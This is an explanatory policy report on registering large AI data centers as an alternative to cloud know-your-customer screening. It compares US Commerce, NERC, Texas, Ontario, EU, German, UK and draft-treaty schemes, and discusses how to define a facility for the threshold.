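# Registering large AI data centers as an alternative to screening cloud customers

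## What customer screening sees, and why some would register the site

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips at once, and governments have begun to ask who controls computing on that scale. One way to find out is customer screening, which requires cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to verify who their customers are and report some of them. The idea comes from banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts that know-your-customer (KYC) checks began there as a defense against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Another way is a site register, an official list of large computing facilities that the companies owning, running or using them keep current by filing declarations. The difference matters most when a company computes without opening an account anywhere, because screening relies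 on customer accounts while a register lists the facility itself.

### How a large AI campus comes to exist

A data center is a building, or part of one, that holds servers, storage devices and network equipment. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, put the number in the United States at about 5,000 in 2024. Data centers range in size from closets to groups of buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A campus is several buildings at one location that share power, network or management.

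To build an AI campus, someone has to acquire the land, put up the buildings and arrange the electricity. The electricity usually comes under a contract with a utility, whose lines meet the site's own equipment at the point of interconnection. Some sites also generate their own power, which may never pass through a utility's meter. Industry analysts call a facility "hyperscale" only if it is rated above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American households need, and some new ones reach 1,000 megawatts.

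Technicians then install the accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, most of them graphics processors. They mount the chips in servers and connect the servers with a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one task, forming a cluster. In one measurement cited by the Congressional Research Service, a machine with eight advanced chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a large model, or about one kilowatt per chip. Half or more of a data center's power goes to servers, storage and network equipment (the IT load), and cooling takes most of the rest. At those rates, a 100-megawatt site could power roughly 50,000 such chips, and more if its cooling is efficient. Accelerators differ so much in speed that analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common model introduced in 2022) that would match their performance.

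An operator keeps the machines running from day to day. The compute user is the company that uses them to train its AI models or serve finished ones to the public.

A single company can own, operate and use a data center, but many companies don't do all three. Some rent space or equipment in a colocation center that another company owns and operates, and cloud providers let many customers use shared machines remotely. Companies can also divide the roles further. A property company may own the buildings, an energy company may run a power plant on the grounds, an investment fund may own the accelerators, a specialist firm may operate the halls, and an AI developer may use every chip in them under one long contract. A campus divided this way looks the same from the road as one with a single owner.

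### The rule proposed in January 2024

The argument for screening treats cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, meaning private firms that do part of a regulator's work. *Beyond Training* (2026) traces it to the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who likened access to cloud computing to the chokepoints that anti-money-laundering law uses in finance. Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules, for instance by cutting a customer off. Providers could do all of this without reading anyone's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Egan and Heim's version, in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold.

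The US Commerce Department had an older worry about foreign hackers. Its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, described the problem in the preamble to its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Hackers were renting American servers, stealing data or spying through them, and quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers who might keep no record of identity. A presidential order of January 2021 told the department to require identity checks. A second order, of October 2023, extended the checks to resellers' customers and added a report on foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposed rule carried out both orders, and it concentrates on foreigners because it grew out of the effort to stop these hackers.

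The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would apply to any American person or company that offers "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. Each provider would write a customer identification program and apply it to every account. The provider would first establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners (individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent) are American. If all of them are, the rule requires no further checks. If any is foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, and would verify identity before opening the account. Providers would also hold their foreign resellers to the same standard and certify the programs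 to the department every year.

Under a separate duty, a provider would have to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks, within 15 days of learning of it. A provider would count as knowing about a deal if it had reason to believe the deal existed or deliberately looked away. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the model of accelerator, and the security around the trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. A provider with a strong program against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from this report. The report would not have to include the address of the data center where the training takes place.

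Commenters raised doubts as early as 2021, when the department first consulted on identity checks. Some predicted that skilled attackers would get around the checks. Others expected that a power to bar certain foreign customers, which the proposal also contains, would send business to foreign cloud companies.

In late 2026 the rule appears to be a dormant proposal. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, still listed the Department of Commerce text as "not yet enacted" in May 2026, though it had last collected the text in March 2025. No final rule or withdrawal notice has surfaced. The rule also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had directed the department to require the training report.

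The customer checks now in force come from export law and are narrower. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to it required a license. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, 2026, restricts this practice. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know the chips will go to an overseas data center that supplies significant computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data center takes on such a customer later, whoever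 makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, must obtain the license. To comply, data centers and chip exporters have to investigate their customers' ownership.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of the chips on a large campus. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China uses screening in a similar way. Its conditions extend to the recipient's own know-your-customer procedures against unauthorized remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury. None of these rules require an American company to file anything if it trains its own model on its own machines in Ohio.

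### Computing that nobody sells

The duty in the 2024 proposal applies when a provider sells a service. The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider for an account, and the product as something "offered to a consumer". A company that trains a model on its own machines buys no such service, so there is no provider to check its identity or report the training run.

An American company that rents its computing also escapes screening, because the rule exempts American customers. A legislature could remove that exemption and keep the rest of the scheme. But even a broader customer rule would not cover a company that supplies its own computing, because there is no customer to screen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same limit in cloud companies' records, which do not cover computing on a company's own premises and which nobody adds up across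 providers. It also notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others or move part of it to another country.

It is less clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition covers leases. The Bureau excluded domain-name registration because a registrar provides no computing resource to the customer. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a lease of an empty hall with power and cooling, since the landlord supplies no processing, storage or networking, even if one tenant fills the whole building with accelerators. If the landlord also owns the servers, the definition does cover the arrangement, even if the parties call their contract a lease, because it expressly includes "dedicated" services, in which one customer has an entire physical machine to itself.

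An operator who installs and runs machines that the tenant owns falls between these cases. The definition describes a service whose consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". This tenant doesn't manage the hardware but does own it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition applies, and a company with a reason to avoid the rule would choose a contract that helped it do so.

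One of the proposal's worked examples does include a building owner. Corporation A, an American company, trains a model for a foreign Corporation B on computers in a facility owned by Corporation C. Corporation A must report the training run, but the example gives Corporation C no duties. That makes sense if the aim is to identify B, but it also means that the company that controls the building, and perhaps holds the power contract, never deals with the regulator. Landlords have been used to this position. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) observes that operators who only hosted their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls did not much concern them.

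### The case for starting from the place

A government could instead require a declaration for every data center above a certain size, whether or not its operator sells computing to others. The Commerce Department moved partway toward this later in 2024 by proposing that companies report large computing clusters. The case for a full site register depends on three claims, any of which could be false.

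One reason to register sites is that the most powerful computing is concentrated in a few large, visible places. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) summarizes an argument from Sastry and colleagues (2024) that computing is a useful policy lever because it is concentrated, detectable and quantifiable, and because its holders can deny it to others. Electricity use supports the same conclusion. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 estimate that training one large model took 25.3 megawatts, and that the power such training requires could double every year. After two doublings, a single training run would need more than 100 megawatts, the size at which analysts begin to call a whole facility hyperscale. If the pattern holds, a register would need to cover only a small part of the country's 5,000 or so data centers.

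The claim is weaker for the use of finished models than for their training. *Beyond Training* reports an argument by the scholar Alexander that capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have made control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, since people can run them far from any big provider. This counts against a site register as much as against customer screening, because a model running in a thousand small server rooms would not appear on a list of large sites. Large-scale work may also be spread over several sites, and regulators evidently expect some computing to be spread this way. The export rule of November 2026 adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

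The case for registration also assumes that a site exists whatever the contract says. Companies can turn a cloud account into a lease, or a lease into a joint venture, by signing new contracts, and each change may determine whether a customer-screening rule applies to them. The buildings, cooling plant and grid connection stay where they were. This is the most attractive feature of a register, but it is easy to overrate, because the government cannot tell from a building whose model is running inside it. If it wants that name as well, somebody has to supply it, and the answer will again depend on contracts that the parties could have written differently. Accelerators can also be moved elsewhere while the building remains on the register.

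Finally, a register needs a registrant, a company legally required to file the entry and keep it up to date. A physical site makes one easier to find, because the land has an owner, the grid connection has an account holder, and the staff have an employer. A regulator should always be able to find at least one of these companies, but that company may not be able to answer the register's questions. On a shared campus, the company that is easiest to identify may know the least about the computing. For example, the owner of a leased shell can state its address and power capacity but may not know how many accelerators the tenant has installed, while the AI developer who knows exactly what is running may never have seen the power contract.

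## Registers already proposed or in force

Regulators in North America and Europe have already written rules requiring large computing sites, or the companies behind them, to report themselves. Most of these rules come from grid bodies and energy ministries. They are meant to keep the power supply stable or save electricity, and they require little information about AI. The US government drafted one scheme specifically for AI, but it never took effect.

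### The Commerce Department's cluster reports

The October 2023 order behind the customer-screening proposal also required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they sold computing to others. The reports were to cover the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which is close to the minimum entry in a site register.

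The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out this instruction that September (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would require a company to report if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or a site of about 200 megawatts. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

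A company with something to report would email the bureau each quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. The email would also list activities planned for the next six months, so the bureau could learn of a cluster before it began operating. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to clarify a complete answer.

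The wording of those questions is the weak point for anyone who hopes to copy the rule. The preamble repeats the order's demand for each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The binding text does not. It lists four topics that the bureau's questions must address:

- training activities and the security around them
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them
- the results of adversarial safety tests
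- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

All four topics concern models. The bureau could have asked for a cluster's address, since the topics "may not be limited to" those listed in the text, but it did not have to. A company that owned 100,000 accelerators but trained no models of its own would have received a questionnaire that mostly did not apply to it.

The proposal would also have produced a record of events more than a current list of sites. The trigger for reporting is "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession", and a company that finished its cluster years ago is doing none of these. The preamble suggests that such a company would still have to report, because it extends the duty to those that "have developed" large clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the binding text. After a first report, a company with no new activity would confirm this for seven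 consecutive quarters and could then stop reporting. If the binding text prevailed, a large cluster that nobody expanded or used for a very large training run could go without any filing after about two years, even while running at full power. A register needs each entry to stay active, with someone regularly confirming it, until the site closes.

The duty also applied to persons rather than sites. It covered American citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. As written, it would therefore have required an American company to report a cluster it acquired in Norway or Malaysia. A register of domestic sites could not cover such clusters, although the bureau would have found it harder to check reports about them.

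The bureau's stated purpose helps explain these choices. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president survey American industry to see whether it can supply the armed forces. It argued that the government needed to know how many companies were building powerful models or had the hardware to do so, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and what dangerous capabilities the developers had found. A cluster matters to that inquiry mainly because it shows that its holder could train a powerful model, and its street address adds little.

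The bureau collected some of this information once, through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. The proposed rule would have made that survey an ongoing requirement. The survey did not target companies that held large clusters but developed no models. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the instruction behind this rule too, and the bureau has issued no final version. Someone drafting a register could still use the order's short list of fields and the practice of asking about plans six months ahead.

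### Registering computing as a grid load

The most advanced register of large computing sites in North America is meant to protect the power grid and is unrelated to AI policy. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), writes and enforces the standards that keep the high-voltage grid stable. These standards bind the companies on NERC's registry, such as utilities and power-plant owners. Data centers have so far been only customers of those companies.

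Data centers protect their servers by switching to backup power when the voltage dips. If many of them switch in the same second, the grid loses a large block of demand and has too much generation. In a presentation to a Texas working group in April, NERC (2026) cited disturbances involving data centers in Virginia and cryptocurrency facilities in Texas among its reasons for extending its programs to large loads. A larger disturbance followed on July 22 in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion, where data-center load dropped after a fault that the grid's equipment had cleared as expected. In the briefing *NERC Computational Load Update*, Eric Meier (2026) of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, put the drop at roughly 3.8 gigawatts, the full demand of 38 campuses of 100 megawatts each.

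NERC published its first criteria for registration on April 1, 2026. They created one new category, the "computational load entity", meaning an end-user of power for computing or a company that hosts such end-users. A company would have to register if its site had at least 20 megawatts of load connected at a single point of interconnection of 60 kilovolts or more, and at least one megawatt of that load was computing. Under these criteria, a large factory with a one-megawatt server room might have had to register as a computational load entity.

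FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of July 16, required NERC to file reliability standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026, and set the same deadline for the registration criteria. NERC had already planned to finish by then, but the commission wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order also required a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. Its seven pages deal only with grid stability and do not mention who trains AI models or what those models can do.

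After comments on the first draft, NERC issued a revision on August 19 that split the single category into a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator. In the notice announcing the revision, NERC (2026) explained that it needed new categories because its working group on large loads had found gaps in the existing standards, and an industry survey supported that finding. Companies have to be on the registry before the new standards can bind them. The registry is therefore used to assign duties, and information about each site is collected later, under the standards.

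The revised draft also changed which sites count. In *NERC Computational Load Standards*, Thomas Brinckman (2026) of the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy explained the new terms to other power companies. A site must now "primarily" contain information technology, and its owner and operator must register if its total connected load is at least 50 megawatts, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more. The definition lists AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services as qualifying uses. By NERC's count, based partly on its own surveys and partly on a commercial database, American data centers drew about 41,800 megawatts and would add nearly 37,700 more by the end of 2027.

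Along with the criteria, NERC (2026) put three new standards and changes to two existing ones out for comment. The first new standard matters most for designing an AI register, because it governs the data that grid planners collect to simulate a site's electrical behavior. Under the August draft, as Meier summarizes it, planners must request at least the settings that determine when the site disconnects and how it recovers, the amount or percentage of information technology equipment, and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment.

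Planners ask what a site is used for because training runs thousands of chips in step, which can make power demand rise and fall very differently than it does at a site answering scattered requests from the public. An AI regulator would have a different reason for asking but could reuse the field almost unchanged. It might need to tighten the wording, because an owner could truthfully describe how the load behaves without saying which AI work causes it.

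The updating rule is better than the Commerce Department's. Owners must refresh their data at least every 13 months, even if nothing has changed. They must also send new data when the finished site differs from the plans, or after any "qualified change", a term that each regional planner defines and publishes. Such an update does not restart the 13-month period, so a company cannot use a minor filing to delay the full one. Owners must also document that the simulation settings match the equipment in service. Few other registers of computing sites require such evidence.

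The other two standards are less useful as sources of fields for a register, though they would add a lot of measurement. One requires owners and operators to send operating data to the companies that run the grid in real time, keep a working line of communication with them, and follow their instructions. The other requires recorders on the site's circuit breakers and main transformers to capture what happens during a disturbance.

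Comments on the standards closed on September 18, and the standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, noted that NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve them, and that the limits of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts had not changed. In November, NERC sent its proposal to FERC, and PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, sent a separate one, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. Brinckman had estimated in August that FERC would approve NERC's package in the first quarter of 2027. As of early December 2026, the registry is a proposal awaiting a decision, with a good chance of becoming binding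 within months.

If FERC approves the proposal, the United States will have a list of the companies that own and operate most of its very large data centers, and grid planners will have a regularly updated file on each site. That is more than any AI agency has. But the planners need the files for simulations and have no reason to compare developers' computing power. The minimum data list omits the number of accelerators and the name of the compute user. The definition of a site also excludes any campus that runs entirely on its own generators, with no connection to the high-voltage grid.

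### Texas and Ontario

Texas acted before NERC. ERCOT's rules treat any new customer of 75 megawatts or more as a large load. The state's utility commission approved that threshold in May 2025, and the legislature wrote it into law the following month through Senate Bill 6. Brinckman's comparison shows that the category has no voltage test and does not distinguish computing from heavy industry.

Senate Bill 6 is a law about connecting to the grid, and its disclosures serve that purpose. The legislature worried about speculative projects, in which one developer asks several utilities for power and builds only where it gets an answer first. A large customer must therefore tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. It must also show that it controls the land and disclose its backup generators, which the grid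 operator may call on in an emergency. These disclosures would help an AI register indirectly, since they separate real sites from speculative ones and reveal generation behind the meter, but they don't cover whose models will run there. The state comptroller separately lists data centers that qualify for a sales-tax exemption, and that program does distinguish the occupant from the owner and operator.

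Canadian grid rules come closest to requiring data centers to disclose AI work. Ontario's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), studies the effect of each proposed site before allowing it to connect. A draft of IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads* lists the data an applicant must supply for this study, including the type of load and the class of hardware. Its examples of load types are cloud computing, AI training, AI inference (the use of finished models) and cryptocurrency, and its examples of hardware include clusters of graphics processors. The applicant must also supply its planned load for each year until the site reaches full size, and an electrical diagram detailed enough to show the computing equipment.

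Those answers are more useful than NERC's "expected use" because they separate training from inference. The yearly schedule also helps, because AI campuses often open one hall at a time, and a single capacity figure can be far too high in the first year or far too low in the third. However, Ontario's operator does not ask for the number of accelerators, and it asks its questions when a company applies to connect, long before an outsider could compare the answers with what the site does. The current version, IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dates from September and also covers metering, start-up tests, and an assessment of how much the site's load fluctuates.

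### Energy and security registers in Europe

European governments have had registers of data centers for longer, and theirs cover much smaller sites. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive introduced a reporting requirement for data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand. American analysts start calling a data center hyperscale at 200 times that size. A March 2024 regulation set out the details. Operators first reported in September 2024, and the regulation calls for a report by May 15 each year after that. The reports go into a European database.

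The report identifies the site, its owner and its operator, and gives its location and its type, such as a colocation center or an enterprise data center serving one company. It also lists the power demand of its installed computing equipment, floor area, total electricity use, the share of that electricity that reaches the computing equipment, water use, waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. These figures let officials judge efficiency, which is the directive's purpose. Server capacity is the closest to a measure of computing power, but it doesn't count accelerators separately. The database publishes totals for each country and for the EU, and keeps the figures for single sites confidential.

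The annual electricity measurements would be more valuable to an AI regulator than the rest of the file. Actual consumption shows whether somebody is using the power a site could draw, and the split between computing and cooling removes much of the guesswork in relating consumption to rated power. But these figures come a year late, and an AI developer can fill a new hall with chips and train a model in less than a year.

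Germany applies its own version through the Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023. The act sets a lower threshold, 300 kilowatts, and created a national register that passes data to the European one. Operators report by March 31 for the previous year. The fields largely match the EU's, including the names of the owner and the operator. Unlike the American schemes, the German act also requires data center operators to tell their customers each year how much energy the customers' own equipment used. Operators of shared buildings must therefore already divide energy consumption among their tenants, and an AI register could include the same breakdown without requiring a new kind of record. The energy register has no field for the tenants' names.

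The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to guard against disruption. It would bring data centers under the country's rules for essential services, alongside hospitals and power companies. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a rated computing load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to identify themselves to a regulator, manage security risks and report serious incidents. The higher threshold for private sites is sensible in a law about public services, since fewer people suffer if one company's private servers fail. For AI oversight it would be a mistake, because it would exempt more of the developers that compute on their own machines, which customer screening already misses.

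### Declared sites in a draft AI treaty

Treaty proposals rely less on trust, because a government that has promised to limit its AI development might have a strong reason to lie, whereas a company that files a report with an energy ministry usually has little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would stop the largest training runs. Member countries would have to locate clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, bring them together in declared facilities and open those facilities to monitoring.

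Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the draft treaty would cover clusters thousands of times smaller than the Commerce Department's proposal would have. Under the domestic schemes, a company puts its site wherever it likes and reports it, whereas under the treaty an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation. No group of governments has adopted the draft. It is mainly useful to people drafting domestic rules for how it measures computing capacity. It counts accelerators by performance, which a regulator would otherwise have to infer from megawatts.

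### What each scheme collects

Only the Commerce Department's proposal and the draft treaty were written for AI oversight. NERC, Texas and Ontario wrote their rules for the grid, the EU and Germany for energy and climate policy, and Britain for the security of essential services. These purposes explain most of the gaps below. Electrical engineers need megawatt figures and an emergency contact, and energy ministries need annual consumption. Neither group needs to know whose model is running, and none of the schemes in the table has a dedicated field for the tenant. A drafter could take most of an entry from existing rules (the owner and operator from NERC or the EU, the use and hardware class from Ontario, and the total computing power from the 2023 order) but would have to add a field for the compute user's name.

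A dash marks a field that does not appear among the provisions described above.

| Scheme | Written for | Power | Accelerators | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2023 order and 2024 proposal | AI oversight and defense industry | — | Total computing power, in the order | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | — | Only if it holds the cluster | Training activities | Order revoked in January 2025; no final rule |
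| NERC, August 2026 drafts | Grid stability | Yes | Share of IT equipment only | Yes | Yes | — | Expected uses or behavior | Proposal with FERC since November |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | Grid connection | Yes | — | The customer seeking power | — | — | — | In force since June 2025 |
| Ontario (IESO), draft requirements | Grid connection | Yes, year by year | Class of hardware | The applicant | — | — | Cloud, training, inference or crypto | Version 3.0 issued in September 2026 |
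| EU reporting duty | Energy and climate | Yes, with actual consumption | Server capacity only | Yes | Yes | — | Type of data center | First reports in 2024 |
| German register | Energy and climate | Yes, with actual consumption | — | Yes | Yes | — | — | Enacted in 2023 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Security of services | Rated load, as a threshold | — | — | Yes | — | Own use or service to others | Introduced in November 2025 |
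| Draft treaty, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI oversight | — | Yes, in H100-equivalents | — | — | — | Subject to monitoring | Proposal by a private group |

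## Deciding what counts as one facility

A rule that requires every large facility to register has to define what counts as one facility. The size threshold applies to each facility separately, so the definition determines how many registrations a company files and sometimes whether it files any. Drafters can draw the boundary around a building, a campus, a grid connection or a cluster. They must also decide how to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

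### Four possible units

A building is the easiest unit to check, because it has an address and an inspector can count it. But developers of large AI sites put several buildings on each one. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, expect the four largest AI campuses, all in the United States, to draw a total of 10.1 gigawatts by 2030. If each building drew 100 megawatts, a register of buildings would list these four projects as about 100 entries.

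Some definitions divide sites even more finely. A California bill, AB 1577, included in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), defines a data center as "a room, or portion of a room, in a building" used mainly for computing equipment, with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts. Three tenants in one building could therefore have three data centers. This suits a bill about energy and water efficiency, since each hall may have its own cooling, but in a registry it would split a large AI project into many small entries.

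Counting a campus as one facility matches the way companies plan, power and guard these projects, but the boundary of a campus can be hard to draw. A public road may run through the middle, or rival companies may own neighboring halls in the same business park. A rule based on campuses needs either a maximum distance between buildings or a test of what they share, such as power, network or management.

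Utilities already record the capacity and account holder of every grid connection, but connections don't match facilities one for one. One substation can supply several companies, and a campus may have several substations, either to get more power than one can deliver or to have a backup. A campus that generates all its own power has no grid connection, so it wouldn't appear in these records. Xie and colleagues project that on-site generation will supply 20 percent of the electricity used by American AI data centers by 2030, though many of those sites will also have a grid connection.

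The cluster comes closest to what an AI regulator wants to measure, which is how much computing can work on one task. Its boundaries follow the network, so a building whose tenants run separate networks contains several clusters, and a single cluster can span several buildings. But those boundaries aren't visible from outside, and technicians can change them by moving cables or reprogramming switches, without any construction that would alert a regulator.

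### NERC's change of wording

NERC's registry, which still needs FERC's approval, has used two of these units. The April 2026 draft used the grid connection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), its criteria covered companies that contributed to "an aggregate connected load capability" of at least 20 megawatts at a single point of interconnection.

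Because the draft used the word "aggregate," it counted the combined load of all the companies behind a substation. Ten companies drawing two megawatts each behind the same substation would together have reached the 20-megawatt threshold, and all ten would have had to register. But the draft did not add up load across substations. A company that supplied a 36-megawatt campus through two 18-megawatt substations would have stayed off the registry, because neither connection would have reached the threshold. A neighbor with a 20-megawatt campus and one substation would have had to register.

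The August draft starts from the site instead. The text Brinckman presented defines a site as "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location" and counts load that arrives through "one or more points of connection". Load from all the substations now goes into one total, so a large campus can no longer escape registration because of how its owner wired it, whether or not the owner meant to avoid the rule.

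The August wording was a return to earlier practice. In a 2025 alert to the power industry, NERC had already defined a large load to include several facilities "at a single site behind one or more point(s) of interconnection". Texas uses nearly the same wording, according to a presentation at a NERC technical conference (2026).

The words "at a single location" limit which buildings count as one facility. Meier left them out when summarizing the August definition for a Texas working group. Without them, "one or more buildings" could mean every data center a company owns in the state. Even with them, the definition sets no maximum distance between buildings and leaves unclear whether a road or a property line divides a location. It also doesn't require the buildings to have the same owner, so two companies with adjoining 30-megawatt halls could reasonably disagree about whether they share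 a 60-megawatt site.

A drafter can reduce the problem by setting one threshold for a single data center and another for a group. Colorado's SB 26-102, another bill in the Caltech collection, covers a new data center with a peak load above 30 megawatts, or several new ones with a combined peak above 60 megawatts. A company that persuades the regulator to count its campus as three data centers may therefore still have to report. The summary of the bill does not specify how close together the data centers must be.

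### The Commerce Department's network test

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register but never put into effect, treated the cluster as the unit to be reported. A company would have had to report any group of machines "transitively connected" by a network faster than 300 billion bits per second (300 Gbit/s) if their combined peak performance exceeded the threshold.

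"Transitively" means that machines count as connected if a chain of fast links runs between them, even without a direct link. Suppose a company has four servers, A, B, C and D, and 400-gigabit links join A to B and B to C. A and C have no direct link, but both connect to B, so all three belong to one cluster. D connects only to C, through a 100-gigabit link, which is too slow to count, so D is outside the cluster. If the company replaces that link with a 400-gigabit one, D joins the cluster, even though its data must pass through C and B to reach A.

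Mathematicians call such a set a connected component. To find it, the regulator would draw a point for each machine and a line between any two machines whose link exceeds 300 gigabits per second. Each cluster is a set of points that are all connected, directly or through other points in the set, with no lines to points outside it. The regulator would then add up the peak performance of the machines in each cluster and compare the total with the threshold.

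The proposal needs to cover indirect connections because servers in a data center rarely connect directly to one another. They connect to switches, which pass data between them. If a rule counted only direct links, a company could argue that a hall with 50,000 accelerators contained no connected servers.

The wording does not mention a building, address or distance, so two distant campuses can count as one cluster. This is its main advantage over NERC's, but two points are unclear. Four parallel cables of 100 gigabits per second carry 400 together, and the limit could apply to each cable or to their sum. "Data center networking" may or may not include a long fiber line leased from a telephone company. A drafter could settle both points by counting the combined capacity of all links between two machines or halls, regardless of distance or who owns the line.

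A harder problem is that the limit does not change with the size of the cluster. Four hundred gigabits per second is roughly what a single H100 gets in a typical training cluster. One cable of that speed between two campuses with 50,000 accelerators each would legally make them one cluster, even if it could carry only a tiny part of the traffic needed for ordinary training across both. The limit works well for deciding whether a server belongs to a hall. For links between campuses, a limit that rises with the number of accelerators at each end would be more accurate, though harder to write and to check.

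### Two campuses under each unit

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A company has a campus of three buildings that draw 45, 25 and 20 megawatts. One substation supplies the largest building and another supplies the two smaller ones, so each substation carries 45 megawatts. The company has a second campus 30 kilometers away, with one 40-megawatt building and its own substation. The machines on each campus share a fast network, and a fiber line joins the two campuses. The register's threshold is 50 megawatts, the figure in NERC's August draft.

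| Unit | Entries | Load of each entry | Entries that cross 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 | 45, 25, 20 and 40 MW | None |
| Grid connection | 3 | 45, 45 and 40 MW | None |
| Campus | 2 | 90 and 40 MW | The 90 MW campus |
| Cluster, if the fiber carries more than 300 Gbit/s | 1 | 130 MW | The single entry |
| Cluster, if the fiber is slower | 2 | 90 and 40 MW | The 90 MW cluster |

The company draws 130 megawatts, enough for about 65,000 accelerators, but it registers nothing if the unit is the building or the grid connection. The campus unit covers the three buildings but misses the second site. Only the cluster unit covers both sites, and only if the fiber between them is fast enough. If the second site drew 60 megawatts instead of 40, every unit would cover it, but the building and grid-connection units would still miss the larger campus.

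The example also shows why a drafter should choose the unit and the threshold together. At NERC's original threshold of 20 megawatts, all three grid connections would have exceeded the threshold, and the April wording would have worked well enough here. If NERC had raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and kept that wording, neither campus would have been covered. Commerce's threshold, which is measured in operations instead of megawatts, would not have covered the company either, because 65,000 H100s reach only about two-thirds of it.

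An AI register would probably work best if each campus were one entry and the network determined which campuses must file. Each entry would then have one location that an inspector can visit, and it would list the buildings, the grid connections and any fast links to other campuses. The regulator would add linked campuses together before applying the threshold. In the example, the company would file an entry for each of its two campuses because together they form a 130-megawatt cluster. The export rule of November 2026 already adds linked data centers together in a similar way.

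### Telling an AI site from other data centers

None of these units is specific to AI, since bank data centers and cryptocurrency mines also have buildings and substations. NERC has no reason to separate them from AI sites, because all of them can disturb the grid. A drafter who wants to list only AI sites can use the equipment a company declares, the site's main purpose, or physical signs.

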